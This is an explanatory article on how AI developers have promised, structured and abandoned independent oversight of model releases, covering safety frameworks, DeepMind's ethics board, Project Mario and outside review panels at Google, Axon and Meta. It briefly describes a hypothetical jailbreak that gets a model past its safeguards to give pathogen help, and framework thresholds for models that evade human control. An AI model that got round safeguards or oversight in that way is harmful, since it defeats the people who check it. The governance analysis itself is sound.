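# Commitments by AI Developers to Independent Oversight of Safety and Deployment

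## What counts as independent oversight of an AI release?

Independent oversight of an AI release is review by people whom the developer's management does not appoint, pay or remove at will, and who do not profit from the release. Since 2014, several developers of advanced AI, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have promised some version of it. Their promises have included an ethics board, panels of outside experts, a review board run jointly by two companies, control by a nonprofit, and a trust that elects directors. Most of these commitments began voluntarily, and they differ greatly in what the overseers could do if they disagreed with the company.

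A system can be in use long before the public sees it. Deployment includes public release, but also a partner's product that runs on the model and use inside the developer's company.

### How a developer decides

Most companies that train frontier models (the most capable models of their time) follow a frontier safety framework, a published set of rules for how to test a model and what safeguards a given result requires. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first framework, 11 other companies followed, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on these frameworks.

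OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the usual steps for reviewing a model before launch. It covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Testers run automated evaluations on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to estimate what a determined misuser could get out of it. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI's own leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, such as giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. If it has, the group also reviews a report on the planned safeguards and how well they performed in tests. It can then recommend launch, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others.

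The chief executive or a designee decides whether to launch and accepts the remaining risk. The advisory group cannot block a launch by withholding its advice, because the leadership may decide without it. The board of directors may reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can see the process and demand reports. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, refers readers to the same chain of authority.

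Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out a similar procedure. The chief executive and a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and what the company may do as a result. They then promptly tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. But if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers rivals already create, the board and the trust must both approve the assessment.

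Executives also tend to make the final decision at other developers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR, collects the rules of twelve developers. At Meta a leadership team approves the model, at Microsoft executive officers or their delegates do, and at Amazon senior leaders do. Cohere's chief executive has delegated the decision to the chief scientist. The "Frontier AI Governance Board" at G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, consists of four company officers, including the general counsel. The South Korean company Naver comes closest to an exception, since its board or the board's risk management committee decides on the risks that a working group refers to them.

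### Why the timing matters

Delaying a release puts off a developer's revenue and may give a competitor the lead. Safety rules also reflect this pressure. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its own safeguards if a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without them, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, stays more protective than the rival and judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. Going ahead with a release can harm other people, and the developer cannot always reverse it. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) people have already downloaded.

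Review in the last week before launch also misses risks that arise earlier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that training and testing stronger models internally had itself become riskier. The company had evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the framework's highest danger level. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Management made these decisions itself, and overseers with a say only over public launches would have had no part in any of this.

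Outside review can also come too late because executives may act on a risk report before the reviewers comment on it. Anthropic has committed to sending outside reviewers its risk report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It says it will try to move the outside review ahead of the board's.

### Five questions about independence

A body's independence depends on who appoints and removes its members, who pays them, what they get to see, what they can decide, and who can enforce their decisions. A failure on any one of these can make the body useless, even if it does well on the other four.

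The easiest thing to check is who appoints the overseers. OpenAI's leadership picks the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. The members may be expert and frank, but they depend on the people they advise to keep their positions. Management can also reorganize the staff who do the testing. Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*, relays a Financial Times report from August 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which tested whether models could aid a biological or cyber attack, and merged it into other groups.

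It is less clear whether a reviewer paid by the developer is independent. Financial auditors take fees from the companies they audit, and few people conclude that every audit is worthless. The reviewer's independence depends on whether the company can punish an unwelcome finding by ending the contract, and on how badly the reviewer needs the contract. Under Anthropic's policy, a reviewing organization may hold no financial interest in Anthropic, the individuals involved may have no close personal relationships there, and the reviewer should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income. The trust must approve the choice of reviewer, a power that Anthropic gave it in April 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have each agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026. As reported,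 these newest commitments are looser, because each company picks its own auditor.

Overseers who see only management's summary cannot judge the testing behind it. They have better access if they can see raw test results, question the testers, or run their own tests by right. OpenAI promises outside evaluation of a model's capabilities only if it judges that a launch warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Anthropic gives its outside reviewers a nearly complete report, withholding only what the law or its legal rights require. But it commits to a full outside review only when a model can automate AI research to a very high degree and the public version of the report omits something important. Otherwise, the trust has to request one.

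Whether an overseer's decision holds depends largely on where its power is written down. A company can rewrite a policy on its website through its own procedures. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The 2026 version separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. A power in the company's charter is harder to remove, and an agreement with a state official gives someone outside the company a reason to object. The 2026 auditing pledge has neither a charter provision nor a state agreement behind it. Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI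 developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as part of a self-regulatory approach, and Stan notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

### Degrees of power

Overseers' decision-making power ranges from almost none to control of the company. The table sorts the powers by what each lets overseers do and by what happens if the overseers are slow, divided or absent.

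| Power | What the overseers can do | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Read reports and ask questions | The launch goes ahead |
| Advising | Recommend for or against | The launch goes ahead |
| Delaying | Hold the launch for a time or until someone meets a concern | The launch goes ahead |
| Approving | Withhold consent | The launch waits |
| Choosing directors | Change who sits on the board | The sitting directors and their executives decide |

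Anthropic's executives make decisions and then inform its trust, which has a right of approval only in the one exceptional case described above. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) described OpenAI's plans for a purely advisory body, the Frontier Risk Council, made up of security practitioners. OpenAI also has a Safety and Security Committee, formed in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2025). Peters reported in The Verge in September 2024 that the committee would have the power to delay launches over safety concerns.

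The right-hand column matters because a board that "may reverse" a release has great formal power, but has to learn of the problem, meet, agree and act before the launch date. When overseers have an approval right, management has to persuade them before the release can go ahead.

### The legal forms behind the promises

A fiduciary duty is the legal duty of directors or trustees to act for someone else's benefit. In an ordinary company, directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders. This makes profit the natural measure of their decisions, though courts give them wide room for judgment and the duty does not oblige them to launch every product at the first opportunity. A charity's directors owe their duty to its mission.

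A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, directors must also weigh the interests of people the business materially affects. Anthropic has this form, and so does OpenAI's business, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) identifies as OpenAI Group PBC. The form protects directors from the complaint that shareholders lost money if they postpone a profitable launch for safety's sake, but it protects them about equally well if they approve the launch. It adds no new overseer, and shareholders normally still elect the board.

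A nonprofit has no shareholders, but it can control a business by holding voting shares or a right to appoint the directors. Final authority then belongs to people who owe their duty to the nonprofit's mission and may accept a financial loss that an ordinary board would not. In practice, though, the business has the staff, the computers and most of the money, and the nonprofit's directors may depend on the business's executives for nearly everything they know about it.

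An ordinary share usually carries both a vote and a claim on profits, but a company can issue special classes of shares with extra votes, or with no right except to elect certain directors. The founders of Google and Meta kept control of their companies with shares that carry ten votes each. Anthropic's trust also elects directors through a special class. Such shares can therefore entrench a founder or give a vote to people with no stake in the profits. In either case, much depends on who can amend the charter that creates the class.

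### One test result, three bodies

Suppose a fictional company, Tarn, plans to launch a model on Friday. On Monday, its testers find a new jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the model's safeguards. With it, the model gives a novice working help with a dangerous pathogen. Tarn's rules allow one success in a hundred attempts, and the testers count twelve. Engineers can build a filter in ten days, but the chief executive wants to launch on time and add the filter afterwards because a competitor plans to launch the following week.

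If Tarn has an advisory panel of professors, they might see the result on Tuesday and recommend on Wednesday that Tarn wait for the filter. The chief executive can read the advice and still launch on Friday without breaking any rule. The professors can resign and, if their confidentiality agreements allow it, explain why. A public resignation might hurt Tarn more than a ten-day delay would, so threatening to resign could work, but only if the chief executive cares about the publicity.

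A board committee with an approval right is in a much stronger position. If its members withhold consent, the model is not released on Friday. They do not have to prove that the model is dangerous or persuade the chief executive, who must come back with the filter and new tests. But the decision might never reach the committee if nobody at Tarn sends it the result. If the rules require consent only for "major" releases, management may also decide that this one is an update. The full board may have kept the right to overrule the committee or dissolve it.

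Now suppose that Tarn has neither body, but a trust elects three of its five directors. The trustees cannot order a delay. They can call the three directors, and if all three agree, the board can stop the launch by Thursday on its own authority. If the directors side with the chief executive, the trustees have to remove them, assuming the trust's terms allow that mid-term, then find replacements and wait for the new board to meet. That is hard to do by Friday. If the trust elected only two of the five directors, the other three could still outvote the replacements.

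A trust of this kind has more influence over years than over days. Directors remember who elected them, and a chief executive who knows this may allow more time for testing months before a launch. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often this happens, because disagreements settled early and quietly leave little evidence.

### The arrangements by date

- 2014: the ethics board that Google promised on buying the London AI laboratory DeepMind.
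- 2019: Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, one of several outside panels that companies created.
- 2019: control of OpenAI's new for-profit arm by its nonprofit board.
- By 2023: the Deployment Safety Board, a joint Microsoft and OpenAI body that reviewed frontier models before release.
- 2023: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described publicly that September.
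- May 2024: the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board.
- October 2025: the restructuring agreements, OpenAI's undertakings to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.
- September 29, 2026: the White House accord, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe as a set of voluntary commitments by six American companies.
- December 31, 2026: the date by which those six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors.

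## What became of the ethics board Google promised DeepMind?

The ethics board that Google promised when it bought DeepMind met in August 2015 and reached no conclusions. Nobody outside the two companies has seen evidence that it influenced a release. DeepMind's founders then spent several years negotiating unsuccessfully for a stronger arrangement, known as Project Mario. Google's own managers now approve the release of DeepMind's models.

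### A condition of the sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that could do intellectual work at least as well as a person. Google bought the company in January 2014 without disclosing the price. The Guardian put the reported price at £400 million, while Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* put it at around $500 million.

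The ethics board was an acquisition condition, a promise a buyer makes to a company's founders as part of the sale. DeepMind's founders could ask for this condition because they did not have to sell. According to Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google* (2019), they had plenty of cash and a plan to fund their research by designing games. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, told The Guardian that Google's offer was not the best in purely financial terms. DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a "neutral ethics and safety board". Tallinn took no part in the negotiations, but if this account is right, the founders gave up money to get the board.

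The public learned of the promise only through a leak to the news site The Information. Reports of the deal also described a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology. Neither company explained what the board could do, and Popular Science said it had no idea what the condition meant. Tallinn understood that the board would "oversee and consult" DeepMind's future operations, a phrase that could mean anything from a right to stop a project to a right to comment on it.

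### One known meeting

The writer Sebastian Mallaby gives the fullest account of what followed in a book excerpt that the magazine *Colossus* published in March 2026. The safety board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and reached no conclusions.

The choice of Musk as host shows how hard it was to find disinterested overseers. He had put about $8 million into DeepMind in 2013 and later said he did so to keep an eye on progress in AI. A few months after the meeting at SpaceX, he helped found OpenAI, which became one of DeepMind's main rivals. The people who knew and cared most about advanced AI in 2015 were often investing in it or preparing to build it. An overseer with a competing project has reason to delay a rival's release, and the company has reason to withhold information from that overseer.

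In January 2016, five months after the meeting, a Guardian reporter asked Hassabis whether DeepMind would publish anything about the board. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," Hassabis replied. He said that the board was internal, that its discussions were confidential, and that its main purpose so far was to educate its own members. He added that nothing major enough to announce had happened.

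A year later the newspaper asked whether DeepMind still stood by that answer. A spokesperson said the company needed independent experts from outside AI, and it took a long time to teach them about the field. DeepMind still refused to name the members or describe their discussions. Other companies were more open. Lucid.AI, a startup in Texas, had a public ethics board of six, including the AI researcher Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London.

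The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the slow start, telling The Guardian that because the board was meant for long-term questions, it was probably more important to do it well than to do it quickly. That is a fair point about a board preparing for technology that did not yet exist, but it does not justify keeping the members' names secret. Without the names, outsiders could not tell whether the members depended on Google for money or position.

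### The agreement behind the board

The board may have had more power on paper than its quiet start suggests. Hodson reported in 2019 that Google and DeepMind had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drawn up by senior barristers in London, in the year before the sale. It gave the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it, and the deal prevented Google from taking over the company's intellectual property on its own. A person familiar with the transaction said this gave DeepMind solid legal backing and was not just a cosmetic concession.

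Hodson relied on anonymous sources for this, and DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement. Even if the account is accurate, the contract covered only AGI and gave overseers no say over earlier systems. That excluded everything DeepMind was making at the time, all of which fell well short of AGI, including AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, and its software for cooling Google's data centers. Somebody would also have had to declare that AGI had arrived, and Google and DeepMind could easily have disagreed about when.

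The board's membership was another weakness. A second source told Hodson that all three founders sat on it. They may have been sincere about safety, but they were running the research the board was supposed to oversee. They also worked for Google and were waiting for payouts from the sale. Hassabis's stock was probably worth around £100 million, and Alphabet, the parent company Google created in 2015, had reportedly delayed the founders' payouts by two years. The people best placed to enforce the agreement against Google therefore had a lot to lose from a dispute with the company.

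Their real leverage was informal. Hodson found that many of DeepMind's researchers felt more loyalty to Hassabis than to Google, and Google preferred to have them work at arm's length than for Facebook. Successes such as AlphaGo also brought Google good publicity. But such leverage has to be renewed constantly, and it did not cover all of DeepMind's work. In November 2018, Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind's health division, which had its own outside review panel.

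### Project Mario

The founders evidently did not think the 2014 promise was enough, because they soon asked for more independence. When Google reorganized under Alphabet in 2015, Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become a separate company within the group, as Google's self-driving car unit, Waymo, later did. Alphabet executives, including the finance chief, Ruth Porat, opposed the idea. They argued that AI was too strategically important to let go, and that DeepMind, unlike Waymo, had only one customer, Google.

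Project Mario was the founders' attempt to get that independence and a new kind of oversight. According to Mallaby, they proposed a board of three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. In 2016 the plan reached a term sheet, an outline of a deal's main points that usually leaves both sides free to walk away. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected that AI was central to Google.

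The founders also planned to leave Google with $5 billion in backing, of which Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion. At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, DeepMind's leaders told employees that they intended to break away from Google, according to people familiar with the event.

DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, by Hodson's figures, and at that rate $5 billion would have lasted more than ten years. But the cost of frontier research rose steeply, and company filings show that by 2024 DeepMind had used more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital for operating expenses. The founders also could not have taken DeepMind with them, since Google owned it. They could only have resigned, started again and hoped that their colleagues would follow. The threat was serious because the researchers were so valuable, but carrying it out would have left DeepMind's existing technology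 with Google, without the founders' supervision.

The negotiators also discussed turning DeepMind into a "global interest company", which is not a legal form in Britain. The name resembles that of the community interest company, a British form for businesses that serve a community. A public regulator oversees these companies, and the law limits what their owners can take out. A global interest company would have had no such law or regulator, so its protections would have depended on what the parties wrote into its constitution and contracts, and on who could change them.

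By 2018 the terms included $15 billion in funding over ten years. That averages $1.5 billion a year, about four times what DeepMind lost in 2017. Long-term funding is important to such a board because members who have to ask Alphabet for a budget every year will find it hard to refuse its requests. But the deal collapsed, and the talks reportedly ended in 2021.

### Five votes out of nine

On a board of nine, a decision needs five votes. DeepMind and Alphabet would each have had three seats, so in a dispute between them, either side would have needed the votes of two of the three independent members.

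| Independents who side with DeepMind | DeepMind's total | Alphabet's total | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | DeepMind |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | DeepMind |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | Alphabet |
| 0 | 3 | 6 | Alphabet |

Under ordinary ownership, Alphabet can overrule DeepMind whenever it likes, but on this board it would have had to persuade two independent members first. DeepMind's founders would have had to do the same, so neither side could have released a dangerous system if the other side and two independent members objected.

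The board could have done much less when DeepMind and Alphabet agreed. Together they would have had six votes, enough to carry any decision even if all three independent members opposed it, so the independents' role would have been only advisory. If a competitor had just released a popular product, for example, and both DeepMind's researchers and Alphabet's executives wanted to release a response quickly, the independents could have objected and perhaps resigned, but they could not have stopped the release.

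An absence could also change the result. If one independent member stayed away and the other two split, the vote would be four to four, and neither side would have the five votes it needed. The tie would block a release if the rules required the board's consent, but would let it through if releases went ahead unless the board objected. Alphabet would therefore have had good reason to fight over the wording of the rules as well as the number of seats.

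Much would also have depended on who chose the independents. If Alphabet could pick two of them, it could expect to win most disputes. If each side picked one and the two sides had to agree on the third, that third person might decide every serious disagreement. The independents would have needed secure terms of office too. A shareholder with a majority of the votes can ordinarily remove a British company's directors, and Alphabet was DeepMind's only shareholder. Unless the new structure took that power away, Alphabet could have replaced members who voted against it.

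A DeepMind ethics board could govern only DeepMind. Google had another AI research unit, Google Brain, whose staff developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If the board had blocked a DeepMind system, Google might still have built and released something similar elsewhere in the company.

### Google's side of the argument

Google had good reasons to refuse. It had bought DeepMind, was covering its losses and expected to need its research. Alphabet's directors owed a duty to the company and its shareholders, and would have had difficulty explaining to shareholders why Alphabet should pay $15 billion for technology it could no longer fully control.

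Later events supported Pichai's view that AI was central to the business. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, writes that Google feared for its search business and declared a "code red" after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. If Project Mario had succeeded, Google would have been competing with OpenAI while holding a third of the seats on the board overseeing its best-known AI laboratory.

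DeepMind's founders also might not have made better decisions than Google. They were ambitious and wanted to build AGI first, and others distrusted them for that reason. In 2016 Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that its victory would be very bad news. Around 2019 an OpenAI executive suggested that if either laboratory came close to AGI, it should tell the other and the two should work together, so that neither would cut corners on safety. Hassabis preferred to go ahead alone. Without the three independent members, moving control from Google to DeepMind would only have changed which insiders were in charge.

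The weakest part of Google's case is that it had accepted limits on its control in 2014, when it wanted the founders to sell. AI may have become more valuable to Google since then, but that was foreseeable. Tallinn argued for the original board because he thought handing powerful AI to the highest bidder was unlikely to turn out well. As the technology becomes more valuable, this concern grows stronger, and the owner has more reason to resist limits on its control.

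In 2023, after the talks had ended, Pichai merged Google Brain into DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory. This gave Hassabis authority over far more of Google's AI than the nine-member board would have covered, but the authority came with a job that Pichai could change. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chair. He told staff in a note that he wanted time to focus on the big picture and "help influence what is to come", Nolan reports. By then he was also promoting a standards body, which would provide oversight that does not depend on one company's structure.

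### Who approves a release in 2026

Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, runs the laboratory as a senior vice president and reports to Pichai. Google did not appoint another chief executive. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind* lists developing the Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app among his responsibilities, so he oversees both the research and the main product that uses it. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. Google disputes this and says that DeepMind will keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

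Google's *Progress Report*, published in February 2026, names Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves new models. Products built on those models go through separate reviews. The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board, makes recommendations about the long-term risks and benefits of AGI but has no stated power over launches. Some of Alphabet's directors are not Google executives, which gives the council some distance from management, but they still owe their duty to Alphabet.

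Google DeepMind has two more internal councils. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the Responsibility and Safety Council checks research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams involved. Its co-chairs are Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. Legg, the co-founder, leads the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from future systems. This council is the closest thing to a successor to the 2014 board because it covers a similar subject and involves one of the same founders, but it is an internal group led by a company scientist.

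Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives these arrangements some force. It follows the same broad steps as OpenAI's framework, from threshold tests to a review of safeguards. For the more serious thresholds, the company must also write a safety case, which presents evidence that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. Once a model has reached a threshold, the company may release it to outsiders only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk, which gives that function a right of approval over the release.

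The framework never identifies who holds that right. The Launch Review forum is the obvious candidate, but the governance section mentions only clearly defined responsibilities, internal reviews and escalation procedures. The previous year's version was hardly more specific: Google DeepMind (2025) promised that a "corporate governance body" would have to approve the safety case before general release. A member of the policy research group GovAI complains in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the current text does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens if internal teams disagree.

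The required approval also has limits. A small release to trusted testers can skip the full assessment if the governance function considers the remaining risk acceptable. For misuse risks, the review of safeguards applies only to use outside the company. Internal use needs approval if it is high-risk and the model has reached a threshold for automating AI research or evading human control. When judging misuse risk, the company may also consider whether a rival has already released a similar model with weaker safeguards.

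Before launching Gemini 3, Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from independent evaluators, including Apollo Research. Such testers may find problems that Google's staff missed, and management could decide to delay a launch because of a bad result. However, none of them had a vote on whether to launch, and in its current framework Google promises to involve outside parties only where it considers that appropriate.

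Google's managers can be cautious without an outside board. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that on September 30, 2026, the company announced it would keep its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being and restrict who could use it. Google did this despite pressure to catch up. It had already missed several release dates for an earlier model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, and Nolan had described a laboratory that was losing ground and staff to its competitors. But Google can also decide when to lift the restriction.

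### The ban on military use

Google has not published the terms of the reported 2014 ban, so outsiders cannot check how long it was meant to last or which technology it covered. A ban on using the systems DeepMind had in 2014 would hardly apply to Gemini, which Google developed years later with staff from both of its former AI laboratories. If the ban covered everything DeepMind made, the merger of those laboratories would have made it hard to decide what counted as DeepMind's work.

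For several years, a public Google policy covered some of the same issues. In 2018, after a backlash over a defense contract called Project Maven, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. The pledge was part of the company's AI Principles, which it could change on its own, and Google removed the pledge in February 2025.

In April 2026 Google signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. OpenAI, Microsoft and others made similar deals, according to Nolan, while Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Google would presumably have faced some similar pressure if it had kept its older position.

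Staff who objected to the deal had no ethics board to appeal to. More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, a member of DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June after arguing against the deal internally for months. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, publicly called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

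Some DeepMind employees in London began campaigning for union recognition in May 2026, partly to win back some influence over decisions like this one. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, the British conciliation service. In August the two sides still disagreed about which staff the union would represent.

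## How have company-created outside review panels fared?

Few of the outside review panels that companies created voluntarily have lasted. DeepMind's health panel closed after less than three years and Google's AI council after nine days. Most of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned together. Meta's Oversight Board, which has much stronger legal and financial protection than the others, still operates in 2026, but Meta has cut its funding. None of the four could block a product's release, although their advice and protests sometimes changed what a company did.

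### DeepMind Health's reviewers

While DeepMind was refusing to name the members of its ethics board, its health division launched in February 2016 with a panel of nine named outsiders. They agreed a short pledge with the company instead of the usual contract, and took no pay, to signal their independence. Mustafa Suleyman chose them himself. He had worked with none of them before, and wrote that he wanted people who would "yell at us".

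In its first annual report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) described unusually good access. Members signed no confidentiality agreement and could talk to reporters freely. They saw unredacted hospital contracts, and the security firm they hired inspected DeepMind's data center. DeepMind gave the panel £50,000 a year for staff and outside experts, and raised the sum when the panel spent £59,315. In return, the panel had to publish a report every year. It could recommend anything but had no power over DeepMind's products. Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society told the Science Media Centre that other companies working with sensitive data should do the same.

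The panel's first major subject was a transfer of patient records. In late 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital group, gave DeepMind identifiable information on 1.6 million patients to test Streams, a phone app that alerts doctors to possible kidney injury. The panel hired a lawyer, who found that DeepMind had only processed the data on the Royal Free's behalf and had not broken its agreement with the group. The same week, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the law when it handed over the records.

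The two conclusions are compatible, because the hospital was legally responsible for the data. But the panel had no role in reviewing the hospital, so it declined to comment further on the part of the affair that mattered most to patients. Quartz reported that the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind used AI on health data, despite their special access to its systems and staff.

DeepMind acted on much of the panel's smaller advice. It dealt with the 11 weaknesses the security firm had found, none of them high-risk, and, as the panel had asked, published its new hospital contracts. The panel had criticized DeepMind's work with patients and the public in its first report, but judged in its second that this work had improved more than anything else (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018).

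In that report, the reviewers also asked whether Alphabet or a new chief executive could undo DeepMind's promise to go further than the law required ("Could this all be ended?"). They recommended that DeepMind look for ways to make its public promises hold even if its leaders changed or its owners decided otherwise.

By then the panel had become more dependent on DeepMind. Its members were to receive £6,157 a year, which was reasonable because few people could afford to do the work unpaid. But DeepMind's head of applied AI would have the final say on new members, and the reviewers agreed to give the company at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report.

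Five months later, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. Research Professional News reported that the move would end the panel. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the panel was a structure for a British entity and "unlikely to be the right structure" for a global effort. The reorganization removed the unit the panel reviewed, so Google could end the panel without rejecting any of its findings.

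The members may also have had less access than their reports suggested. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, said the members had questioned how much information they received, how much their recommendations counted, and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google.

### Google's nine-day council

Google tried again in March 2019, this time with a panel for the whole company. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, by its global affairs chief, Walker (2019), announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council as a complement to the internal reviews that applied Google's AI Principles. Google selected the council's eight members. They were due to meet four times that year and make recommendations (Adams, *Google Terminates AI Ethics Council After One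 Week*), and would cover subjects such as facial recognition (Reuters, *Google to pull plug on AI ethics council*, 2019).

The dispute over the members began almost immediately. Kowitt (2019), in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*, reported that a group of employees had published an open letter against Kay Coles James, who led the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, calling her views "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". Mobile World Live reported that another member, the academic Alessandro Acquisti, resigned because he did not think the council was the "right forum" for ethical questions. The presence of a drone company executive revived concerns about military uses of AI, according to Inquirer's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019).

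Google closed the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it. It announced the closure in an editor's note at the top of Walker's original blog post, writing that the council could not work as the company wanted "in the current environment".

The council had not yet given any advice, so nobody learned whether Google would have followed it. But its members had little protection, because Google could end their appointments as easily as it had made them. Google's employees had more influence over the council's future than the members did.

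It was reasonable to include a conservative on a panel that would advise on technology for the general public, but also reasonable to object to someone whose views the employees considered hostile to people whom AI systems might harm. An outside body could have made that choice and defended it. Because Google had made it alone, the anger was directed at Google, and dissolving the council was the quickest way to end the dispute.

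### Axon's Taser drone

Axon, which also makes police body cameras, had a longer history of listening to its AI Ethics Board, whose members were experts in technology, policing and privacy. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine of them said that for a time they had seen their influence in some of Axon's decisions, such as leaving facial recognition out of its cameras. Axon had committed to consulting the board but kept the final decision.

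Axon had shown the board a plan for drones armed with Tasers. Input reported that police would use a drone only where it might save an officer from firing a gun. The board advised against even a pilot. Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, responded by proposing Taser drones to stop mass shootings (Barrett, 2022, *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*). His proposal included two features the board had not reviewed: the drones would be placed in advance in schools and other likely targets, and they would be surrounded by cameras with live feeds.

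The members of Axon's ethics board pleaded with the company not to announce its plan for a Taser drone. Afterwards, Smith told the Associated Press that he was pressing ahead, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). In the same story, carried by Fronteras Desk, board member Barry Friedman asked what the emergency was, since Axon would not have a product for a couple of years. The Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) accused Axon of bypassing its commitment to consult the board.

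Nine of the 13 members resigned on June 6, 2022, and Axon paused the project (Government Fleet, *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone*, 2022). The resignations probably contributed to the pause, since Smith had firmly defended the idea only days before. But he was also under pressure from protesters on social media, whom the digital rights group EFF (2022) thanked. EFF was close to the dispute because its surveillance litigation director had sat on the board.

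Pausing was also fairly easy for Axon because it had no finished drone to withdraw. The members who resigned gave up any say over what Axon did next, and the company remained free to resume the project. Reilly reports in *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* that Axon later bought a military drone maker.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, gave its Oversight Board much firmer foundations. The company announced the board in 2018, and it took its first cases in October 2020. It reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. A trust agreement, a company agreement, a charter and a set of bylaws govern the board, and the trust agreement takes precedence if they conflict.

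Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust and cannot take the money back. It announced $130 million in 2019 and later added $150 million, according to the board. The trust controls a separate company that pays the members under contract, so Meta cannot cut off a member's pay over a ruling it dislikes. Meta, then called Facebook, also promised the board its own staff in *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019).

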